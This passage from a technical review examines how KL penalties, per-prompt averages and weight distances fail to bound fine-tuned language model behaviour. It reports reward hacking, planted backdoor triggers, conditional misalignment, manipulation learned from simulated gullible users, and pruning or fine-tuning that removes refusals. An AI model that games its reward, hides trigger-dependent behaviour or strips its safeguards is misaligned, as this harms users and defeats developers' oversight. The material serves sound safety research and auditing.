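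*Catastrophic Goodhart* tested for heavy-tailed rewards in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. On 16,000 responses written by a chat model, Starling's rewards looked roughly normal, which means light-tailed. On random strings of tokens, the smaller model's rewards also looked normal, and Starling's were ambiguous. The paper also reports an automated search for high-scoring strings. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in reward and be 13.35 nats from the chat model. The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible strings, so it can't rule out a rare exploit.

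If reward models are light-tailed, the fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues measured needs another explanation. The most likely one is that error and true value are statistically dependent. The features that earn undeserved reward, such as excessive length, may also make a response worse. In that case, over-optimization affects ordinary reward models even without heavy tails, and heavy tails are a further danger for rewards from other sources, such as financial returns.

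### When the reference policy only imitates trusted people

A KL penalty can also fail because of its reference model. KL divergence has no triangle inequality, so a policy close to an imitation of trusted people can still be infinitely far from the people themselves. Cohen and colleagues prove that even an ideal imitator would not fix this.

Their ideal imitator keeps a weighted list of every computer program that might describe how the people act. It gives more weight to shorter programs and drops those that the data contradict. Any program on the list can be amended to predict the same behaviour until some event E happens, and pursuit of the reward from then on. If E has never happened, the two programs have made identical predictions, so no data can separate them. The amended program is longer, but each extra bit only halves its weight. The imitator therefore always assigns some small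 probability to the people becoming reward maximisers after E.

A tuned policy can wait for E and then switch. The switch adds to the KL divergence only once, by at most 0.69 nats per bit of the amendment. If the amendment takes 100 bits (an invented figure), the total increase is at most 69 nats, or 0.00007 nats per action over a million actions. The increase is small when the event and the reward are simple to describe, and it does not depend on how careful the people were. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events missing from the data, and it does so extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions that are missing from enormous datasets.

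Limiting total variation is worse than limiting KL divergence, even when the reference policy is the trusted people themselves. A total variation limit of 0.01 would let the policy assign 1% probability to an action those people would never take.

The teacher experiment described earlier tested one part of this argument in practice, that a policy can incur a one-time KL penalty for a lasting change of behaviour. Mixtral, an open language model trained only to predict text, served as both the reference model and the student. The reward was a score from 0 to 1 for how positive each student reply sounded. When the teacher said nothing, the student tended to say nothing back, which scored a neutral 0.5, and short turns left room for more of them. With 20 nats of KL divergence, the teacher fell almost entirely silent and switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. With 10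 nats, it fell silent only some of the time.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, then compared pairs of transcripts. It judged the base model better than the 10-nat teacher in 84.7% of pairs and better than the 20-nat teacher in 88.7%. With a limit of 10 nats, the base model should produce the teacher's typical behaviour in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers are repeatedly silent in even that many conversations, so the trained policy was probably further from real teachers than from the base model that imitates them.

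The evidence is narrow because the experiment used one opening transcript, one automated judge and three usable runs at each budget. The resulting teacher was rude rather than dangerous. Silence is also simple in its own right, so the experiment did not test the claim that policies with near-maximal reward tend to be simple.

### Changing the reward, the reference or the divergence

Bounding the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality applies, and a policy 0.011 nats from the reference can raise the expected reward by at most about 0.07. But the bound can itself make the reward wrong. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives the example of a stock-trading agent that has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one if its reward is clipped. A bound also doesn't help much with the problem Cohen and colleagues describe, since each reward in the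 teacher experiment was already between 0 and 1.

Another approach is to make the reward model pessimistic, so that it underrates unfamiliar responses instead of overrating them. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that training against such a model needed no KL penalty. With an ordinary reward model, the policy did much better when trained with the penalty than without it.

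Cohen and colleagues instead propose a pessimistic imitator as the reference policy. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted people gives it. If three plausible models give an action probabilities of 2%, 1% and zero, the reference policy gives it zero. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a human for help. As long as the true model of the people is among the plausible ones, the reference policy never gives an action more probability than the people do. A KL limit measured from it is therefore at least as strict as one measured from the people.

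The agent would need less help over time, but at first it might be unable to act. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for a language model, so there are no experiments. A policy tied this closely to human behaviour might also miss useful strategies that people would not think of.

A third group of replies uses a different divergence. In the example with the 1/t² tail, the chi-squared divergence defined earlier is about 50 at every threshold, so moving further into the tail does not reduce it. With a heavier tail, such as 1/t^1.5, even the chi-squared divergence shrinks towards zero. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) uses Rényi divergences, a family that can penalise large probability ratios more than KL does. It proves that a fixed limit on these divergences prevents unlimited reward inflation when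 the tail falls at least as fast as a stretched exponential, such as e^(−√t). This condition covers many heavy tails, but not 1/t².

*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, uses a chi-squared penalty that compares how often the trained policy and the reference policy visit each state and take each action there. This matters for agents that act in an environment. If an agent makes one unusual move into a different room and then acts normally, few of its action probabilities have changed, but it spends the rest of its time somewhere the reference policy rarely went.

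The guarantee depends on r, the correlation between the training reward and the true reward in the situations that the reference policy visits. The training reward splits into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The standard deviation of the remainder is σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the training reward. When the policy changes, the average of the remainder can rise by at most this standard deviation times the square root of the chi-squared divergence (here without the factor of one half used earlier). Any gain in training reward beyond that must come from an increase in the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives σ√(1 − r²) as the recommended strength of the penalty.

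For example, with r = 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the remainder can account for at most 0.6σ of the gain. If the training reward has risen by 0.9σ, the true reward must have risen too. But r is hard to know, because estimating it requires some independent measurement of the true reward. In several environments built to invite reward hacking, penalizing divergence in visited states gave higher true reward than penalizing divergence in action probabilities. Chi-squared penalties often did better than KL penalties and were less sensitive to the choice of coefficient.

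### Reference resets and gradient regularization

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reward hacks tend to be sharp peaks, where a slight change in the response makes the reward collapse. Training toward flat regions should then keep the policy where the reward model is accurate, even if that is far from the reference model.

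One way to reach flat regions is a reference reset, which keeps the KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy. In theory, this is equivalent to a weaker penalty, since the optimal policy after ten rounds at β = 0.1 is the same as after one round at β = 0.01. In practice, no fixed β matched the resets for a 1-billion-parameter model trained to summarise posts. Its summaries beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% with an ordinary penalty. For one of the four models tested, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, resets made no real difference (82.0% and 82.5%).

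Resets make the penalty less useful as a safety limit. Each round limits only the distance from the previous round's model, and these reverse KL values don't add up to a limit on the distance from the original.

Gradient regularization steers training directly toward flat regions by subtracting a multiple of the gradient's squared length from the reward. The gradient measures how quickly the expected reward changes as the weights change. Ackermann and colleagues compared this method with a tuned KL penalty and with no penalty, using Qwen 2.5 models. The first three rows of the table give win rates against reference responses, judged by another model. The other rows give accuracy on a school mathematics test.

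| Training reward and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Reward model, 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Reward model, 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Rule that checks the answer, 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule that checks the answer, 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
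| Language model as judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model as judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The last row shows the most severe reward hacking. Training without a penalty cut that model's accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%. In such runs, the models learned to fool the judge with stray brackets and invented formatting tags. The KL penalty prevented most of the damage, and gradient regularization did better. When a simple rule checked the answers, the KL penalty didn't help, and it made the smaller model clearly worse.

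The experiments used small models, and the theory behind gradient regularization assumes continuous actions, whereas text is discrete. If the reward is wrong over a broad, flat region, the method might steer training towards that region. Gradient regularization also sets no limit on distance from the reference model, so it gives no assurance about behaviour that the reward doesn't measure.

### Training with verifiable rewards

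The results with rule-checked answers fit a wider change in practice. Developers now train many models on tasks where a program, called a verifier, checks the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and some have dropped the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open system for training reasoning models, leaves it out on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started, so the restriction is unnecessary. It also replaces the reward model with a check of the final answer, to avoid reward hacking. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo also dropped the penalty, while the Kimi team kept it for stability.

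Dropping the KL penalty does not always work. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that removing it easily led to training collapse, and that a coefficient of just 0.0001 prevented this. At that strength the penalty puts almost no limit on the optimal policy, so it probably helped by stabilizing training. The same models still exploited the reward, for example by leaving their reasoning section empty.

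When answers are simply accepted or rejected, every policy that gives only accepted answers earns full reward. The reward doesn't distinguish between these policies, but a KL penalty does. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that as β shrinks, the optimal policy approaches the reference policy restricted to accepted answers, with their relative proportions unchanged.

Those proportions matter if the verifier accepts some wrong answers. Suppose the reference model gives the right answer 40% of the time and a wrong but accepted answer 10% of the time. The optimal policy keeps this four-to-one ratio at every β, so a fifth of its accepted answers are wrong even when the penalty is very weak.

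*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) trained a tiny network, with about 100,000 parameters, on 64 multiplication problems. The verifier accepted the right answer to each problem and one designated wrong answer. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training with no KL penalty reached an accuracy of 0.978. The other 63 problems all penalised that wrong answer, and because all the problems share the same weights, this made it less likely on the one problem where it was accepted. Raising the KL coefficient β to 0.3 removed this benefit and lowered accuracy to 0.821. About 13% of the base model's accepted answers were wrong, and the policy trained with this KL penalty kept that share.

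The opposite happened when all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer. Training without a penalty could then amplify that answer, and at one learning rate the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose by 60 percentage points. In that case, it was better to keep the base model's mix of accepted answers. Li and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty helps only when the reference model's mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach. They planted the wrong answers in a very small model, so the effects may not be the same size in large models.

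A developer cannot tell from the training records which case applies. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this for a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and some incorrect ones. Two versions of a task can have the same accepted responses, but with the correct and incorrect ones swapped. Training produces identical records in both, so an adjustment that reduces errors in one version reduces correct answers in the other. A KL penalty uses only the policies' probabilities, so it cannot guarantee fewer accepted errors without a loss of correct answers. To get around this, Moya and colleagues checked whether some of the accepted responses were actually correct and used those labels to correct the training. In their language-model experiment, verifier reward had been rising while correctness fell, and the correction reversed the trend.

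## Changes confined to a few inputs or tokens

The KL divergence a developer reports for a training run is an average over prompts, and often over tokens too. A model can change completely on a few prompts, or at a few points in its responses, while the reported value stays close to zero.

### How averaging hides a change

Suppose a reference model refuses 99% of harmful requests and the tuned model refuses 1% of them. On those requests, the reverse KL is at least

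0.99 × ln(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 4.5 nats

If harmful requests make up one prompt in a thousand and the models agree on everything else, the average over all prompts is 0.0045 nats. For 300-token responses, that is 0.000015 nats per token.

This result is consistent with Pinsker's inequality, which at 0.0045 nats allows the refusal rate over all prompts to change by up to 0.047. The rate changed by only 0.001. The inequality bounds the average change over the same mix of prompts, but the developer cares about a small part of that mix.

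Because KL is never negative, an overall average of D nats limits the average over any group of prompts to at most D/f, where f is the group's share of all prompts. An overall average of 0.01 nats allows up to 0.1 nats on a tenth of the prompts and 10 nats on a thousandth of them. To rule out the collapse of refusals described above, the overall average would have to be below 0.0045 nats.

Even that assumes the sample includes some harmful requests. A random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing none, in which case the estimate would be zero.

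### Safety training in the first few tokens

The best-known example of a change concentrated in a few tokens comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). Qi, Panda and colleagues compared two early open chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT, with their base models. They used 330 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful answer from another model. At each position in the answer, they computed the KL divergence from the chat model to the base model, given the text so far. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

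Those first tokens largely determined whether a model gave a harmful answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the instructions. The Llama base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them. That fell to 2.1% when the researchers began its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". The chat models gave almost no harmful answers on their own, but did so more than 50% of the time when the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer.

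Ordinary training does little to teach a model more than this. Human-written example refusals don't start with half a harmful answer, and in reinforcement learning a model that always opens with a refusal is almost never scored on anything else. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts the rest with high confidence, and a confident prediction produces only a small gradient. The proof assumes near-certainty, but the measured probabilities levelled off around 0.5, so it explains the tendency better than its exact size.

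Qi and colleagues averaged KL over harmful answers that the chat model would almost never write, so a reverse KL averaged over its own responses could hardly distinguish a model that recovers after a bad start from one that does not.

Fine-tuning can undo safety training at the same positions. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps. The divergence from the original chat model was again largest over the first tokens. They therefore designed a penalty whose strength depends on position. It multiplies each token's gradient by

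w = 2 / (1 + (p_tuned/p_ref)^β)

where p_tuned and p_ref are the two models' probabilities for the training token. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes likelier than it was under the reference model. They set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. A token that has become ten times likelier thus keeps 2% of its normal gradient at positions two to five, and 89% of it later in the response.

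The table gives the percentage of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Fine-tuning data | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Position-weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.5 | 88.9 | 4.6 |
| Examples that teach total obedience | 0 | 79.5 | 8.1 |
| Summaries of conversations | 1.5 | 23.4 | 3.2 |
| School mathematics | 1.5 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The penalty cost little on the summaries, but accuracy in mathematics reached only 37.4%, compared with 41.7% without it. Gemma showed no such loss.

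Besides protecting the opening tokens, which only compensates for shallow training, Qi and colleagues tried to make the training deeper by adding 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. The KL divergence from the base model rose at later positions, and the rate of harmful answers after ten supplied tokens fell from 51.5% to 2.9%. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still make the model harmful. Lyu and colleagues found that a response can also turn harmful after a long and proper refusal, so protecting any fixed number of opening tokens isn't enough.

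Later work shows that shallowness depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages. Their average suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 was 9.0, compared with 3.3 under standard preference training. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) taught models to reason about safety before answering, and their divergence from the base model stayed high throughout responses to safety prompts. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model assesses the conversation before committing to a decision, and the divergence between the versions with and without safety training peaks near that decision. A penalty on the first five tokens would miss this peak. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead constrains safety-related tokens during fine-tuning.

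### Behaviour that depends on a cue

A backdoor is a behaviour that training ties to a cue in the prompt, called a trigger. Qi and colleagues planted one in Gemma by fine-tuning it on 100 harmful requests paired with refusals and 100 that contained a trigger and were paired with harmful answers. Gemma then answered 82.3% of harmful requests harmfully with the trigger and 2.0% without it, compared with 1.8% before fine-tuning. The increase with the trigger requires a KL divergence from the original model of at least 2.8 nats on those prompts. The change in the rate without the trigger requires only 0.0001 nats.

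Ordinary tests detect these changes no better than KL does. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes small models that answer factual questions correctly about 88% of the time, whether or not they contain a backdoor. When an odd phrase precedes the question, the backdoored model agrees with whatever wrong answer the user has suggested. An auditor would have to guess the phrase to find it by testing. *SilentCall* (2026) compared backdoored models with cleanly fine-tuned ones on four safety and factuality benchmarks. On a test of truthfulness, the 8-billion-parameter versions were within 0.3 points of each other. The only sizeable gap was on one benchmark at one model size, and it could have been chance variation between training runs.

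A backdoor can arise without an attacker. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on a mixture of harmless chat and code with hidden security flaws. On the standard questions for emergent misalignment, which are unrelated to code, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. When the same questions came with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% with just 20% insecure code in the mixture, and 31.2% for GPT-4.1.

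Because these questions cover unrelated subjects, this counts as a changed goal, though it shows only when the prompt resembles the training data. If the original model gave such answers one time in a thousand (an assumed rate), the rise to 22.3% would require a KL divergence from the original model of at least 1 nat on prompts with the cue. Models fine-tuned on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat could pass the standard questions but still give misaligned answers when the prompt contained code-related cues.

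In another experiment, the model's behavior came to depend on the user's character. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about something harmful they wanted to do, such as returning to a drug. Most users rated good advice highly. The rest, described in the background text as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, gave high ratings when it encouraged the harmful behavior. Even when only 2% of users were in this second group, the model learned to encourage them while still giving the others appropriate advice.

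The trained model's scores on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not differ from the original model's. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, improved the benchmark scores but barely reduced the manipulation. The experiment shows that training can produce a targeted change without anyone planning it, but not how often this would happen with real people, because the users were simulated and their vulnerability was written into the prompt.

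### Spending a KL budget where it does most harm

A limit on KL divergence protects better against random drift than against an optimizer. Random drift would reach a dangerous policy only by chance, whereas an optimizer searches the policies within the limit for the one with the highest reward. If that reward depends on one small part of the model's behaviour, the optimizer can use all of the allowed divergence to change that part. An unsafe policy may therefore be only a modest KL divergence away from a policy known to be safe.

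A penalty with a fixed coefficient has a related weakness. The RLHF objective averages both the reward and the penalty over prompts, so a prompt's rarity reduces its weight in both by the same factor and doesn't change the best response to it.

Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for encouraging a harmful plan and 0 for anything else, and it can earn the 1 only with the 2% of users who are vulnerable. If the reference model encourages these users 1% of the time and β is 0.1, the optimal policy encourages them 99.6% of the time. The divergence is about 4.6 nats with these users and 0.09 nats averaged over all users. If only one user in 10,000 were vulnerable, the policy would still encourage that user 99.6% of the time, but the average would be 0.0005 nats.

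Real training falls short of this optimum because it has to find the rare opportunity first, and because all prompts share the same weights, so a change on one tends to spread to others. But the method Williams and colleagues used still found the 2%, even though it explores only by sampling responses at random. A separate limit for each prompt would stop an optimizer from concentrating the total allowed change on a few prompts. However, a limit of 5 nats per prompt would still allow refusals to fall from 99% to 1%.

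### Choosing prompts and looking at extremes

One remedy is to measure KL on prompts chosen for their relevance to safety and report the result separately. Springer and colleagues give the theoretical reason by showing that the loss of a skill equals the divergence on that skill's prompts. In the refusal example, a hundred harmful requests would be enough to show a divergence of about 4.5 nats. *SAVeR$^2$* reports high divergence on safety prompts and very low divergence on general ones for the same models. That change was meant to make the models safer, so a high value on safety prompts is a reason to read the responses but not proof of harm.

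Choosing prompts works only for dangers that someone has thought of. The results of Dubiński and colleagues suggest using prompts that share features of the fine-tuning data, such as its format and subject matter. Williams and colleagues likewise note that a language model judge could spot the more blatant manipulation, but only in conversations like those used in training, which an outside tester may not have. Neither approach helps against a deliberately planted phrase unless the phrase is in the data that the auditor sees.

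Another remedy is to replace the mean with a high quantile or the maximum. When one prompt in a thousand has changed, the 99th percentile of the per-prompt divergence is still zero, while the maximum over 1,000 random prompts has a 63% chance of revealing the change. The maximum also tends to grow with the sample size, so a threshold for it makes sense only for a fixed number of prompts.

Taking the maximum distance over tokens is prone to false alarms. *EOPSA* (2026) classified the tokens on which a model and its safety-trained teacher diverged. Safety-critical tokens made up 29.0% of them and accounted for 48.3% of the KL divergence, and the rest of the divergence came from differences in style. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) examined tokens that a base model favours more than its safety-trained version does, and most of the common ones were punctuation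 and formatting. A change in how a model starts lists might therefore produce as large a maximum as the loss of a refusal.

### Behaviour too rare to sample

Auditors usually want to know how often a bad response occurs, but they can't determine this from a KL value. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, split the divergence into three terms. One comes from the change in the failure rate and equals the lower bound for rare events given earlier. The other two come from changes in the relative frequencies of different failures and of different acceptable responses. The same KL value can therefore occur with many different failure rates.

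Counting failures directly is expensive. If a behaviour has probability p, the chance of missing it in n independent samples is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, n must be about 3/p:

| Rate of the behaviour | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |

By the same formula, 2,000 samples without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.15%. Telling whether a change has made failures more or less common takes even more samples. Reichherzer and colleagues needed a few hundred thousand samples to distinguish two models that both rarely wrote a certain insecure line of code.

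Most safety tests sample one or a few responses per prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five open models 313 plainly harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when sampled once per request, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when sampled 10,000 times per request. The figures for Olmo-3-7B were 0.3% and 17.9%.

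Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers. The method alters the model's internal activations so that harmful answers become common, then samples from this altered version. It weights each harmful answer by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the altered one. This matched direct counting with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a rate of around one in 10,000.

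Reichherzer and colleagues' method uses the reference and tuned models together to estimate how often each fails. It applies the change that safety fine-tuning made to token probabilities in reverse, going past the original model until failures are frequent. It measures the failure rate there and how fast it is changing, then extrapolates back to the two real models. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. With about 1,000 labelled responses, the method estimated rates of around one in 100,000. It requires both models' full token probabilities and a direction of change along which the failure becomes common.

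Rare prompts need a different kind of extrapolation. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability of a bad response for each prompt in a small test set and look at how the highest probabilities grow with the number of prompts. In their model, each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −ln p by a constant factor, where p is the probability for the worst prompt. If p is 0.1% among 100 prompts and 1% among 1,000, the factor is two thirds, and the forecast for 100,000 prompts is about 13%. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of misuse among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their tests of the worst prompt for misuse, 34% of the forecasts were too low.

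*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare model behavior using only prompts and replies. The method breaks a rare event into steps, so that a probability of one in 10,000 becomes four successive probabilities of one in ten, each easy to measure. It took as few as 200 queries to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long responses. The prompts came from an artificial distribution, so the results can be used to compare models but not to predict rates in real use.

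All these estimates apply to a stated set or distribution of prompts. Jones and colleagues assume that future prompts resemble the test prompts, and a trigger that never appears in the test prompts has no effect on their forecast. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested two ways to address part of this problem. The first, importance sampling over prompts, has to find an input that produces the bad output, which can be as hard as guessing a trigger. The second needs no such input because it fits a distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and extrapolates into the tail. On tiny models, for outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, both methods beat plain sampling, but importance sampling was generally the more accurate of the two.

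## Distance between weights

The distance between two sets of weights does not depend on a choice of prompts, unlike a KL value or a measured failure rate. Two models with identical weights behave identically on every prompt, including one that contains a trigger nobody has guessed. A small but nonzero distance is much harder to interpret, because some weights affect behavior far more than others.

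### Four norms and two penalties

The L1 distance between a tuned model and a reference model is the sum of the absolute differences between their weights. The L2 (Euclidean) distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, so large individual changes count for more. The spectral distance applies to one weight matrix at a time and is the length of the longest output that the change in the matrix can produce from an input of length 1. The Fisher-weighted distance is √(ΔᵀFΔ), where Δ is the vector of weight differences and the Fisher matrix F weights each direction of change by its effect on the model's output probabilities.

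The table compares three invented changes to a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights.

| Change | L1 | L2 | Spectral |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight rises by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every weight rises by 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Every weight moves by 0.001, up or down at random | 1,000 | 1 | About 0.06 |

The L2 distance is the same in every row. The spectral distance is small in the last row because random changes mostly cancel when the layer adds up its inputs.

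The spectral distance limits how much one layer's output can change, but later layers may amplify the difference. If each of 32 layers could double the difference, the limit for the whole network would be about four billion times looser than for one layer, and too loose for any developer to use as a guarantee.

The simplest penalty on weight distance, often called L2-SP (for "starting point"), adds this term to the training loss:

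(λ/2) × Σ (θ_i − θ_ref,i)²

Here θ_i is a weight of the model in training, θ_ref,i is the same weight in the reference model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, multiplies each squared difference by F_i, that weight's diagonal entry in the Fisher information matrix, computed on data from the old task. Weights that hardly affect the old task can then change freely.

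EWC uses only the diagonal because the full Fisher matrix of a model with 7 billion weights would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. The diagonal omits interactions between weights. Suppose only the difference between two weights affects the output, and their part of the Fisher matrix has diagonal entries of 100 and off-diagonal entries of −100. EWC gives the same penalty for raising both weights by 0.1 as for raising one and lowering the other by 0.1, although the first change leaves the output the same and the second changes it a lot.

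In their paper on *RAFT*, a method for limiting forgetting, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) object that L2-SP and EWC "ignore functional behavior" and are resource-intensive for large language models. The first objection fits L2-SP better than EWC, which does take outputs into account, though only for the data used to measure F. Both methods have to keep a second copy of the weights in memory, and EWC also needs the diagonal of F.

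### Large moves that change nothing

Raw distance can be large even when two models behave identically, because many different sets of weights compute the same function. For example, the ReLU activation keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. If a hidden unit (an intermediate value inside a layer) uses ReLU, multiplying its incoming weights by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the network's output unchanged. If the unit has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, they become 100 and 0.01, an L2 distance of about 99 from the original weights. The gated layers in Llama models allow the same rescaling between one of their two incoming matrices and the outgoing one.

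Reordering hidden units doesn't change the output either, as long as each unit keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights. But if the units' weights are unrelated, a random reordering moves the layer by an L2 distance of about 1.4 times the length of its weight vector. Setting every weight in the layer to zero moves it less, by just the length of that vector.

Fine-tuning starts from the reference model and changes its weights in small steps, which generally doesn't reorder units. These false alarms are therefore most likely when an auditor compares separately trained models or examines a model that someone has deliberately disguised.

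### From a change in weights to a KL divergence

For small changes in weights, the Fisher matrix links weight distance to KL divergence. If s is the gradient of a response's log-probability with respect to the weights, the Fisher matrix F is the average of s sᵀ over the reference model's own responses. For a change in weights Δ, ΔᵀFΔ is therefore the average of (s·Δ)², where s·Δ is roughly the resulting change in a response's log-probability.

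Forward KL is minus the average change in log-probability over those responses. To second order, the change for one response is

s·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of its log-probability. The average of s is zero, because the probabilities always sum to one and any gains must balance the losses. Differentiating the same fact once more shows that the average of H is −F. This leaves

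KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

with an error that shrinks as the cube of the length of Δ. Reverse KL has the same approximation, so the two directions agree when the change is small enough.

Suppose a model has two weights and F = diag(100, 0.01). A step of length 0.1 along the first weight gives a KL divergence of ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 nats. The same step along the second gives ½ × 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.00005 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the first step can change a refusal rate by at most 50 percentage points, and the second by at most half a point. The second weight would have to move by 10 to give a divergence of 0.5 nats.

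An L2 distance of d therefore limits KL only if the developer knows λ_max, the largest eigenvalue of F. The limit is then about ½ λ_max d². A step in a random direction usually changes KL far less, because its expected effect depends on the average eigenvalue. If a model has a billion weights, one eigenvalue of 100 and the rest zero, a random step of length 0.1 gives a KL of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats on average, while the worst step of that length gives 0.5 nats. A developer who adds random noise to a model and finds it unharmed therefore learns little about what training could do over the same distance.

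The approximation fails for large changes and can greatly underestimate the divergence caused by new behaviour. Suppose one weight adds directly to the log-odds of a harmful response that the reference model gives one time in a million. The Fisher value for that weight is p(1 − p), or about 0.000001. Raising the weight by 13.8 raises the probability of the harmful response to about one half. The formula gives a KL divergence of 0.0001 nats, far below the true values calculated earlier for this change (0.69 forward and 6.2 reverse). Like forward KL, a Fisher matrix averaged over the reference model's responses is better suited to detecting the loss of common behaviour, such as refusals, than new behaviour.

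### Refusals can depend on few weights

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the weights responsible for refusals in two Llama-2 chat models. They scored each weight by its size times the gradient of the loss, which estimates how much setting the weight to zero would change the loss. They computed one set of scores on refusals of harmful requests and another on ordinary instructions. They then set to zero the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary instructions.

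Removing less than 3% of the weights in the 7-billion-parameter model raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90%. Average accuracy on seven general tasks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally. When Wei and colleagues removed the top refusal weights without first excluding those that were also generally useful, accuracy fell to about 35%. The weights most important for safety are thus often important for general tasks as well.

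The attack success rate here is the share of harmful requests that get a reply without any of the usual refusal phrases. Nonsensical replies count as successes, so the accuracy scores are needed to show that the model still works.

*How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (Karamat and Chamon, 2026) narrowed the search on the same 7-billion-parameter model. Before any change, the model's accuracy on a small set of general benchmarks was 52.2%.

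| Weights set to zero | Attack success | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2.95%, from all matrices | 91% | 47.1% |
| 0.19%, from the matrices that produce each feed-forward layer's output | 53% | 51.6% |
| 0.04%, from the matrices that produce each attention layer's output | 20% | 52.0% |

Karamat and Chamon have not yet compared these results with those from removing the same number of weights at random. And 0.19% of this model is still about 13 million weights.

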